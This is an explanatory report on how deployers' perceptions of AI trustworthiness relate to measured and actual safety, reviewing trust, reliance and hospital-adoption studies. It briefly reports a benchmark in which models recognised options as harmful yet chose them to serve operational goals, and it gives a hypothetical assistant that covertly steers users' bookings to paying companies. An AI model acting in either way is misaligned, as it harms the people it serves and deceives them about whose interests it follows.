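# Perceived and measured alignment in decisions to deploy AI

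## What do perceived, measured and actual alignment mean?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with people's instructions, intentions and values. Researchers mostly study it in the model, the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It matters just as much to *deployers*, the people or organisations that decide whether to use an AI system, as distinct from the company that built it. A hospital choosing software to draft clinical notes is one example. Deployers can rarely observe how safe a system is, so they judge it from a demonstration, the price, the supplier's name and perhaps a certificate or a test report.

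*Perceived alignment* is how far people believe that an AI system will act safely, honestly and in their interest. *Measured alignment* is what tests, audits and trials show about how safely, honestly and reliably it behaves. *Actual alignment* is how the system behaves in real use. Measurements estimate actual alignment imperfectly, and people's beliefs may not match the measurements. All three terms cover a wide range of behaviour, from getting a drug dose right to pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. Most of the evidence on deployers concerns accuracy, false statements and harmful advice, and little of it concerns a model's goals or values. A finding about accuracy does not carry over to goals.

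### How the three come apart

Perceived alignment can be higher or lower than actual alignment. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, collect experiments in which people distrusted systems that deserved trust and trusted systems that did not. They explain that people cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from *cues*, which are observable features such as the look of an interface, a company logo, a reported accuracy figure or a colleague's recommendation. For the judgement to be accurate, cues that are relevant to the system's real quality must be available, and the person must notice them and give them the right weight. A human-like manner tends to raise trust, but it is not a relevant cue because a developer can add it to any system, regardless of what the system can do. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible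 Trust in AI Systems*, warn that some attempts to earn trust through cues are deceptive.

Perceived and measured alignment can differ even when a good test exists and the buyer has read the results. Studies cited by Schlicker and colleagues suggest that lay people give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to results from large-scale testing. Someone who has watched a tool answer five questions well may keep that impression even if a test on thousands of questions contradicts it.

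The gap between measured and actual alignment is easier to overlook. Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to meet emissions limits in the laboratory while exceeding them on the road. The gap can also arise without fraud. Suppose, as in an illustration from Schlicker and colleagues, that a program classifies skin cancers with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A test set with nine light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one would give an overall accuracy of 93.5%, which is slightly too low for light-skinned patients and far too high for dark-skinned ones. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the product around a model also changes how the model behaves.

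A test can also measure the wrong thing. *ManagerBench* (2025), one of the few sources here that examine a model's priorities rather than its accuracy, tests how language models choose when safety conflicts with operational goals. The models' ratings of how harmful various options were broadly matched those of human judges, but many of the same models then chose the harmful option when it served the operational goal. A buyer who saw only the ratings would know how well the models judge harm but not which options they choose.

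Even when two of perceived, measured and actual alignment agree, the third may differ. A buyer may believe an honest test report and still be wrong about the tool because the test cases did not resemble the buyer's own. Schlicker and colleagues would call that assessment justified but inaccurate. Staff may distrust a tool that tests well and works well. The measurement may also be wrong, as when nurses who have used a tool for months correctly suspect that it misses cases the supplier's benchmark never included.

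### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Much of the research on trust starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. This willingness depends partly on a general disposition to trust and partly on three beliefs about the other party. *Ability* is competence in the relevant domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster, aside from any profit. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

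Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a mentor may have great skill and a spotless reputation but no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to that mentor. A mentor who means well but does not understand the company could harm the employee's career.

Software has no attachments, so the concepts of benevolence and integrity have to be adapted to apply to it. Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* applies them to the technology together with the organisation that runs it. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who object to such discrimination could see the system as high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity, a difference that a single "trust" score would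 hide.

Singh and Mayer use "trustworthiness" for the truster's evaluation, whereas computer scientists commonly use it for a property of the system. In the rest of this report, "trustworthiness" means the property of the system, and the truster's evaluation counts as perceived alignment.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trustworthiness relative to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects, such as correct predictions or equal treatment of different races. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong. There is no trust without perceived risk, so a survey that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures very little.

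Trust is *warranted* if trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Suppose a user trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so polish and accuracy often go together without either causing the other. If the model got worse but the interface stayed the same, this user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. A user who relied on the model's track record would lose confidence as the record worsened.

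On this account, trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. A person can understand how the model reasons and find the reasoning sound, or can rely on evidence of its behaviour from expert opinion, records of real use or test sets. Few buyers can follow the reasoning of a large language model, so they mostly rely on evidence of its behaviour. They are then trusting the evaluation, which is warranted only if the evaluation is good.

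The definition has two limits that matter for deployment. Jacovi and colleagues model an individual user rather than an organisation, and they set aside trust that rests on the developer, which they class as trust between people. But a buyer may have to rely largely on the supplier's reputation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) includes trust in the developer. It separates *competence trust*, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its task, from *alignment trust*, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. In its example, a user regards an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but the assistant is designed to steer bookings towards companies that have paid for this. The assistant could be very good at booking holidays, but the developer knows whose interests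 it serves and the user is mistaken about them.

Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because trust involves expectations about motives and machines have none. Gabriel and colleagues reply that users often experience the relationship as one of trust, and that trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who built or checked it. The dispute matters little to a deployer, because a hospital that "merely relies" on a system still holds beliefs about what it will do, and those beliefs can be wrong. A buyer who can verify a developer's claim needs less trust, though Gabriel and colleagues point out that failing to find a fault does not prove that there is none.

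*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is. Overtrust exceeds the system's reliability and undertrust falls short of it. Schlicker and colleagues find the term used inconsistently, for an accurate perception of the system, for a match between trust and some feature such as accuracy, and for the habit of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. The first doesn't guarantee the third, since a clinician may know a tool's error rate and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Whether a system is reliable enough to use also depends on the alternative. A novice might do well to accept a diagnostic aid with 85% accuracy that an expert should refuse.

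### Following an answer, using a tool, buying a system

Studies of trust in AI cover at least three different decisions: whether a person follows an answer, whether a professional adopts a tool for regular work, and whether an organisation buys a system for other people to use.

The decision to follow an AI's answer is the easiest to reproduce in an experiment, because it takes minutes and the person can see the output. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) reviews what shapes decisions that people make with a language model's help, including the model's transparency, the user's emotions, the difficulty of the task and the user's accountability for the result. Such work concentrates on the danger of over-reliance, where a person fails to correct a wrong recommendation.

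A professional who uses a tool every day sees many outputs and may learn where it fails, but the manager who buys it may never use it. Managers depend heavily on secondary cues, Schlicker and colleagues' term for the documents, labels and testimonials that other people produce after making their own assessments. Those people may have had different standards from the deployer's, which Schlicker and colleagues say follow business goals such as higher profit, satisfied employees, and lower risks and costs.

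Even the same person's preferences change with the AI's role. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain consider eight everyday dilemmas with three AI advisors. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's measured values favoured, one argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, and one matched on both. When choosing which advisor to consult, participants picked the one that shared only their reasons in 40% of cases, more often than either of the others. When they considered the same advisors for new tasks, their preferences moved towards the one that matched on both. The share of choices that rejected every advisor rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on the participant's behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and the participants were not buying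 anything. Still, their willingness to use the AI changed so much within a session of about 20 minutes that it would be rash to predict a hospital's purchase from how individuals respond to a chatbot's answers.

Findings about individuals could overstate or understate how much impressions sway an organisation. A purchasing committee with lawyers, security staff and a trial period may filter out impressions that would sway one person. Or it may be swayed more easily, because its members see a sales demonstration and a brand but never the system's daily output. Singh and Mayer note that ability, benevolence and integrity were meant to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals. The concepts may well transfer, but research would need to test whether the findings do too.

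*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. It doesn't prove trust, because people also rely on systems for other reasons. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Singh and Mayer add the case where people have no viable alternative. If a hospital requires nurses to use a tool, its usage figures will include nurses who don't trust it.

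### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Two products do the same job at the same price, and buyers have beliefs about how often each makes a serious error.

| | Error rate buyers believe | Actual error rate | Errors buyers expect per 10,000 uses | Errors they get per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2% | 6% | 200 | 600 |
| Product B | 4% | 3% | 400 | 300 |

A buyer who follows belief picks A and gets 600 serious errors per 10,000 uses, where B would have given 300.

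Buyers can misjudge both products and still choose the better one. Had they underestimated both error rates by two percentage points, they would have believed 4% for A and 1% for B, and chosen B. If *a* is a product's actual error rate and *e* is the amount by which the believed rate exceeds it, buyers pick the worse product, A, when *e*(B) − *e*(A) is greater than *a*(A) − *a*(B). Here buyers overestimate B's rate by one point and underestimate A's by four, so the first difference is five points and the second is three.

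The level of belief matters more when only one product is available and the buyer has a limit. A hospital that tolerates at most 5% would overtrust A by accepting it. A hospital that tolerates at most 3.5% would undertrust B by rejecting it, even though B meets that limit.

Measurement would help these buyers, but how much depends on the number of cases tested. If someone tested each product on 100 cases typical of real use, A would still come out ahead by chance about 11% of the time, and the two would tie about 8% of the time. With 1,000 cases each, A would come out ahead less than 0.1% of the time.

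### What would show that impressions drive deployment?

A buyer's choice of product A doesn't by itself show that impressions drove the decision. To test whether a user's trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring the trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness, and measuring the trust again. The same method works for purchases if we measure adoption instead of trust and also vary the cues. Impressions drive deployment if adoption changes with cues when measured safety stays fixed, or if adoption doesn't change with measured safety when cues stay fixed.

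In an experiment, a researcher could show hospital buyers identical test results for product B, but give half the buyers a famous supplier's name and the rest an unknown one. Or the researcher could show every buyer the same name and demonstration, but give some a measured error rate of 3% and others 6%.

If the famous name raises adoption, then impressions matter, but they don't necessarily outweigh safety, because buyers may respond strongly to both. Comparing the two effects requires varying the name and the error rate in one study and measuring how large a difference in error rate the name can offset. If adoption doesn't change with the error rate, buyers may still care about safety but have considered both rates tolerable, or had good reason to doubt the test. Suppliers with the same *measured* safety can also differ in *actual* safety. If established suppliers fix faults faster in ways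 the test missed, a buyer who favours the name is using evidence about actual safety.

Records of real purchases are even harder to interpret, because price, convenience and integration with existing software vary along with the brand. A hospital that buys A because only A connects to its patient records might still buy it if its beliefs about alignment were fully corrected.

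## What makes an AI system seem trustworthy, and can people tell when it is wrong?

Price and integration do not affect the results of experiments on single answers, because nobody is buying anything and the researcher controls what each participant sees. Most of these experiments use medical advice, though in some, lay people rated legal advice. The experiments concern the accuracy of answers, not a model's goals or values.

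Researchers have systematically varied four cues: an answer's length, how sure it sounds, its supposed source, and a detailed warning about the risks of AI. When trust changes with one of these cues, the cue caused the change. The evidence on fluency and one-line disclaimers is only correlational, and there is hardly any separate evidence on politeness.

### Length and fluency

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of a model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. The participants were Americans, most of them with no special knowledge of the subject. They read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. Newer models have since replaced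 all three.

In the experiments that varied the explanations, 179 people each saw 40 answers in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three degrees of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The shortest style had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The extra text did not help them spot errors. The study measured how well people did this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured there being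 no real difference.

Longer explanations made participants in the experiment more confident without making them better judges. These explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show that padding alone would have the same effect, but a buyer watching a demonstration also sees reasons and words together.

Fluency is harder to isolate, because well-written answers tend to differ in content too. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants rated medical answers written by a language model easier to understand than answers written by doctors, at about 4.5 against 4.3 on a five-point scale. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score, but the doctors had typed theirs on an online health platform, sometimes abruptly and with spelling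 mistakes. Smoother writing may explain the ratings, but the answers also gave different advice.

An AI system can also persuade people without giving an explanation. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate how true ten health claims were, showed them the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker, and let them revise their ratings. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only a verdict that the claim was likely to be true or false. A second group also saw a plausible explanation, and a third saw a bad one, such as one that mentioned cats when the claim was about people. More than half of the people who saw only the verdict moved their ratings towards it. The type of explanation also affected people's ratings, but often less than seeing a verdict did.

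### Confident wording

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the certainty an answer expressed strongly affected how likely participants thought it was to be correct. For all three models, they gave the highest ratings to answers that opened with "I am sure", followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure".

A more recent study seems to disagree. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers classed eight answers as confident and seven as tentative, but participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale of how confident the chatbot sounded, they gave the confident answers an average of 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0. The same ratings differed much more by accuracy, averaging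 5.4 for accurate answers and 4.0 for inaccurate ones.

These averages suggest that participants called an answer confident because they thought it was right, rather than thinking it right because it sounded confident. The study can't settle this, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, showed the answers in a fixed order, and did not check that the tentative answers came across as tentative. One of those answers attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many readers would take as reassurance. Steyvers and colleagues used a much blunter statement of doubt and balanced the versions across questions, so their finding that an explicit "I am not sure" lowers confidence is better evidence about causes. An ordinary "probably" may not have the same effect.

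The certainty a model expresses can be a relevant cue, in Schlicker and colleagues' sense, if it matches the model's own probability of being right. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were worse at telling them apart, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only responses whose wording matched the model's probability, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when its probability of being right is low. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find the right answer when they suspected that the model's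 was wrong.

The experiment may exaggerate how much people overestimate AI in general. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' certainty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident in the models on these questions.

Displaying an AI's certainty also does little good if users don't believe the figures. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, complained that the AI could seem sure of poor answers or unsure of good ones, and that they couldn't tell where the figures came from.

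### Disclaimers and warnings

Most popular chatbots carry a brief notice that AI can make mistakes. Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent link between disclaimers and caution. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and the range was similar when there was not. The 89% was for an answer that called heartburn "never dangerous". Participants also rated that answer the least accurate, so they were probably reacting to the advice rather than the disclaimer. Some of the paper's figures for answers without a disclaimer contradict one another, and the wording of the disclaimers varied. The study is therefore only weak evidence that disclaimers fail to make people cautious, and it does not show what a well-written disclaimer would do.

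Detailed warnings lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual one-line notice below the chatbot's answers. The other four first worked through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations. Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale with the notice alone and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why language models make these errors had at most a small further effect.

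The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85, against 3.97 for people who saw only the notice, and the difference was not significant. A general fall in trust doesn't mean that trust is better calibrated, since people may be rejecting good answers along with bad ones. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to web search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition, but not for emotional companionship.

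The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary use because participants had to rate the importance of every card and write down their reflections, which is far more attention than most users give to a warning. Every group saw at least the one-line notice or the cards, so the experiment can't show whether the notice has any effect. Zhou and colleagues also measured only attitudes, so nobody knows whether the people who read the cards would have followed bad advice less often.

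### Politeness and source labels

None of these experiments varied politeness while keeping the advice the same. Shekar and colleagues cite a study in which experts judged ChatGPT's replies to patients to be both better and more empathetic, but because the replies differed in both ways, we can't tell whether the empathy affected the judgement of quality. Companies can also train a model to be warm or flattering, but that is a separate issue from how people read a given answer.

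The evidence on source labels is much stronger. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults health advice randomly attributed to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They preregistered their main hypotheses and their analysis plan. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the nurse, 3.13 when it was attributed to the AI nurse and 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

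Labelling the source as human raised its credibility, but a claim of specialist medical training gave the AI nurse no advantage over ChatGPT, a general chatbot. The word "medical" on a product could still help a supplier, because each participant saw only one source, and a buyer who compares a specialised product with a general one side by side might well respond to the difference. ChatGPT also had the advantage of being familiar.

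The researchers varied the advice as well as the label. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as that between human and AI sources. Surprise affected judgments about whether the patient should take the advice more than the label did. The penalty for surprising advice was also more than twice as large for chest pain as for a question about diet.

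The real effect of a label is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who could not say which source the advice came from, and many users of a hospital portal would not be able to say.

Participants rated the human nurse higher than either AI on competence and benevolence, two of the beliefs that Mayer and colleagues distinguish, although all three sources scored above the middle of the scale. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that the same label can raise one person's trust and lower another's.

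### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

The study by Shekar and colleagues is a common source for the claim that people can't tell when an AI system is wrong. It used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to answer 150 questions that patients had posted online. Four physicians judged 56% of the answers highly accurate. About 100 people took part in each of three experiments. When they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

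Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about level with them. They also said they would follow the low-accuracy advice, some of which was potentially harmful. "Low accuracy" covered any answer that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" or worse, which is a looser standard than being wrong. The study is out of date as a measure of how often AI gives bad medical advice, since newer models answer medical questions much more accurately. That improvement doesn't show whether people have become better at noticing the errors that remain.

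Denecke and Gabarron provide some evidence that people can notice a chatbot's errors. Participants rated inaccurate advice about two points lower for trust than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, a far larger effect than any other in the study. Age, gender, health literacy and experience with chatbots made no significant difference. Even so, between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each inaccurate answer as accurate. The highest share accepted the chatbot's answer that a headache was due to eye strain or dehydration.

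*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants who saw no sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers but only 67.2% of right ones, and were more confident about the wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and they warn against generalising from the result.

These findings are consistent if people mostly judge whether an answer is plausible. Plausibility is a good guide to accuracy when common knowledge is correct. Most adults know that heartburn can sometimes be serious, so they reject a chatbot's claim that it never is. On questions that most people get wrong, the wrong answer seems more plausible. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people found accurate but surprising advice less credible, which also fits this explanation, because people who penalise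 surprise will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. None of these studies set out to test the explanation, but it would account for one study finding that people are good at spotting errors and another finding that their judgments mislead them.

Better models could also make errors harder to detect. Sergeeva and colleagues point out that badly trained models often produce errors that a careful reader can see, such as an answer about the wrong condition. More capable models tend to produce specific, relevant falsehoods that the reader can't check from the answer alone. Buyers who see no obvious errors in a demonstration may therefore still not know how often the model makes subtle ones.

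Explanations don't reliably help people tell when an AI is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true after reading an AI's explanation, some retrieved passages, or both. When their judgement was wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People can check an answer instead of judging it by how it looks. Many participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did so, even when the system gave them no information about its uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Others did not, and one explained, "I trusted the AI". The interface displayed its verification tools prominently, which probably encouraged checking.

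In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify what users wrote in real conversations after an AI had made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of 368,644 such exchanges. Some of the others may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. The logs don't show whether the answers were right. They also don't show what caused the checking, because the wording of an answer varies with the topic, the user and the model.

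In the same logs, about 32% of the AI's answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some of the systems may have displayed sources that the logs did not preserve. Even so, a user who takes "according to research" as a sign of reliability will often have no source to check.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

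In three recent experiments, clinicians accepted some bad medical advice and failed to use much of the good advice, even though they should be better than the public at recognising bad advice.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines rhetorical misalignment as an AI presenting information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the information itself would justify. The study recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis, and could then change their answers. Over 939 trials, their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials, averaged across eight models.

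| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain (points) | Answers changed | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% | 23.2 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 | 30.0% | 93.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8 | 31.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% | 18.5 | 28.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.0 | 25.3% | 81.8% |
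| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 15.1% | 6.6% | 8.6 | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 2.7% | 8.0 | 18.0% | 54.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 10.1% | 3.2% | 7.0 | 19.0% | 50.6% |

Every model helped more often than it harmed, and the more accurate ones generally helped most. A harmful rate of 2% or 3% is only a handful of trials per model, so the differences between the stronger models mean little. The two Tülu models are the same small Llama model with different further training. They were right equally often, yet people changed their answers much more often after reading the SFT version's output. This hints that presentation had an effect, though the difference could also come from the reasoning.

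People who started with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong and in 5.6% when it was right. In 19 trials, participants switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one even though the model's answer was correct. One did so after fixing on a single phrase in the analysis. Of the written reasons the researchers coded, 58.9% involved deferring to the AI as an authority.

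This doesn't show that wording caused the harm. The models wrote their own analyses, so the facts and arguments differed along with the language. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and some people change a right answer on a second look anyway. Cheng and colleagues ran a separate test that varied the wording while holding the facts fixed, but its decision-makers were language models instructed to reason either rationally or with human biases. The rational and biased decision-makers disagreed in 14.6% of cases for the smallest Llama model and 1.1% for GPT-5.1. At most, this suggests that wording could matter, and that it matters less with stronger models.

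In the human study, the larger loss in accuracy came from advice that people did not take. The models answered correctly in 65.0% of trials, while participants' final answers were correct in 57.5%. Participants would have done better on average by copying the AI every time, and much better when the AI was one of the strongest models.

The same pattern is stronger among dermatologists. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists judge whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists recorded a first judgement, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which five cases it got wrong.

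When dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their judgement in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct judgement in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas always following the AI would have given 79%.

The dermatologists may have kept their correct judgements despite bad advice in 85.6% of the relevant cases mostly because they rarely changed their minds, not because they recognised the AI's errors. They gave up a correct judgement for bad advice in 14.4% of the relevant cases, and an incorrect judgement for good advice in 10%. If they had been recognising the AI's errors, they should have switched much more often when the advice was good. The comparison is imperfect, because the cases that a dermatologist gets wrong may be the hard ones.

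The scoring also makes the dermatologists look less open to advice than they were. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and a judgement of "malignant" counted only above 60. Küper and colleagues measured movement towards the advice as

weight of advice = (second judgement − first judgement) / (AI's judgement − first judgement).

A dermatologist who moved from 40 to 44 after the AI gave 80 would have a weight of 4/40, or 0.1, which is close to the study's average. If the lesion was malignant, that small step in the right direction would count as ignoring the AI under the scoring. On the finer measure of weight, the dermatologists did give correct advice slightly more weight than incorrect advice.

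In a small pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations, counting failures to respond in time as rejections.

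Participants did distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones, accepting about 84% of the correct ones. But they still accepted about two-thirds of all recommendations, although the AI was wrong more often than not over the whole session. They did so even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right and lost points for accepting bad advice.

Expertise may explain part of the contrast with the dermatologists. They were judging images in their own field, while most of the nurses were assessing diagnoses and recommendations that would often be a physician's responsibility in practice. The difference in study design could matter as much. The dermatologists gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's, whereas the nurses saw the recommendation straight away and never recorded a diagnosis of their own. A hospital can choose either arrangement for its own software.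 The comparison suggests that the order might affect reliance on the AI, but only an experiment that varied the order alone could show this.

### Why trust ratings predict reliance poorly

A deployer who asks staff how much they trust a tool may learn little about how well they will use it. Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave the AI's advice. Küper and colleagues also report that it explained 24.1% of the variation in taking up correct advice and 21% in resisting incorrect advice, but the test statistics printed beside those percentages imply about 6% and 4%. The higher figures appear to be correlations that the paper mislabelled as shares of variation.

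The link is stronger in other studies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which explains 18% of the variation. If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one who reports more trust would also rely more on the AI about 64% of the time. For the dermatologists, the figure would be about 58%, while chance would give 50%. Trust ratings can therefore help a manager predict which members of staff will follow the AI, but not reliably.

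People can trust an AI system less and still accept its advice, partly because trust is rated by degree while accepting advice is often a yes-or-no decision. In one of the two series of cases in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6, below the middle of the scale, when the first wrong recommendation appeared. Still, 16 of 34 people accepted that recommendation. A drop in trust changes a person's behaviour only if it takes them below the level at which they would refuse, which varies between people and cases.

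People also rely on AI because they have nothing better. Participants in the exam experiments by Steyvers and colleagues chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A participant could therefore doubt the model's answer and still sensibly accept it. The dermatologists, by contrast, could think well of the AI and still prefer their own judgment. How much a person relies on a system depends on their confidence in the alternative as well as their trust in the system, but a trust questionnaire measures only trust in the system.

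A person's general trust in a tool also can't show which of its answers they will follow. Two nurses might both rate their trust at five out of seven, even though one rejects the tool's mistakes and the other rejects its good advice. Among the dermatologists, higher trust was associated with following more advice, both correct and incorrect. Raising staff trust in a tool could therefore increase both the benefit and the harm.

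Measures of reliance can also overstate an AI's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may agree with an AI simply because both reached the same conclusion. In 53% of the dermatologists' cases, their first judgement, the AI's judgement and their final judgement were all correct. Counting those cases as reliance would make the dermatologists look very dependent on the AI, though it had probably changed nothing in most of them. A hospital that records only how often its clinicians end up agreeing with a tool has the same problem. It would also need to know what they thought before seeing the tool's answer, and to include some cases in which the tool is wrong.

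## What predicts which hospitals adopt AI?

The best evidence on which hospitals adopt AI comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology complete it. Just over half of general hospitals respond. The survey has no questions about how safe hospitals believe their AI to be or how well the AI performs, so the answers show which hospitals adopt AI but give only indirect evidence of why.

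Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey, which ran from April to October. They estimate that 77% of hospitals used *generative AI*, which produces text, and 69% used *predictive AI*, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note.

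The 2024 survey asked a different question from the one behind the 77%, which Richwine and colleagues describe as more than double the 2024 rate. It covered only generative AI that worked inside the hospital's electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files. On that narrower measure, use rose from about 32% to 61%, which is still very fast but close to what hospitals had said they would do. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had such AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year, a total of about 56%.

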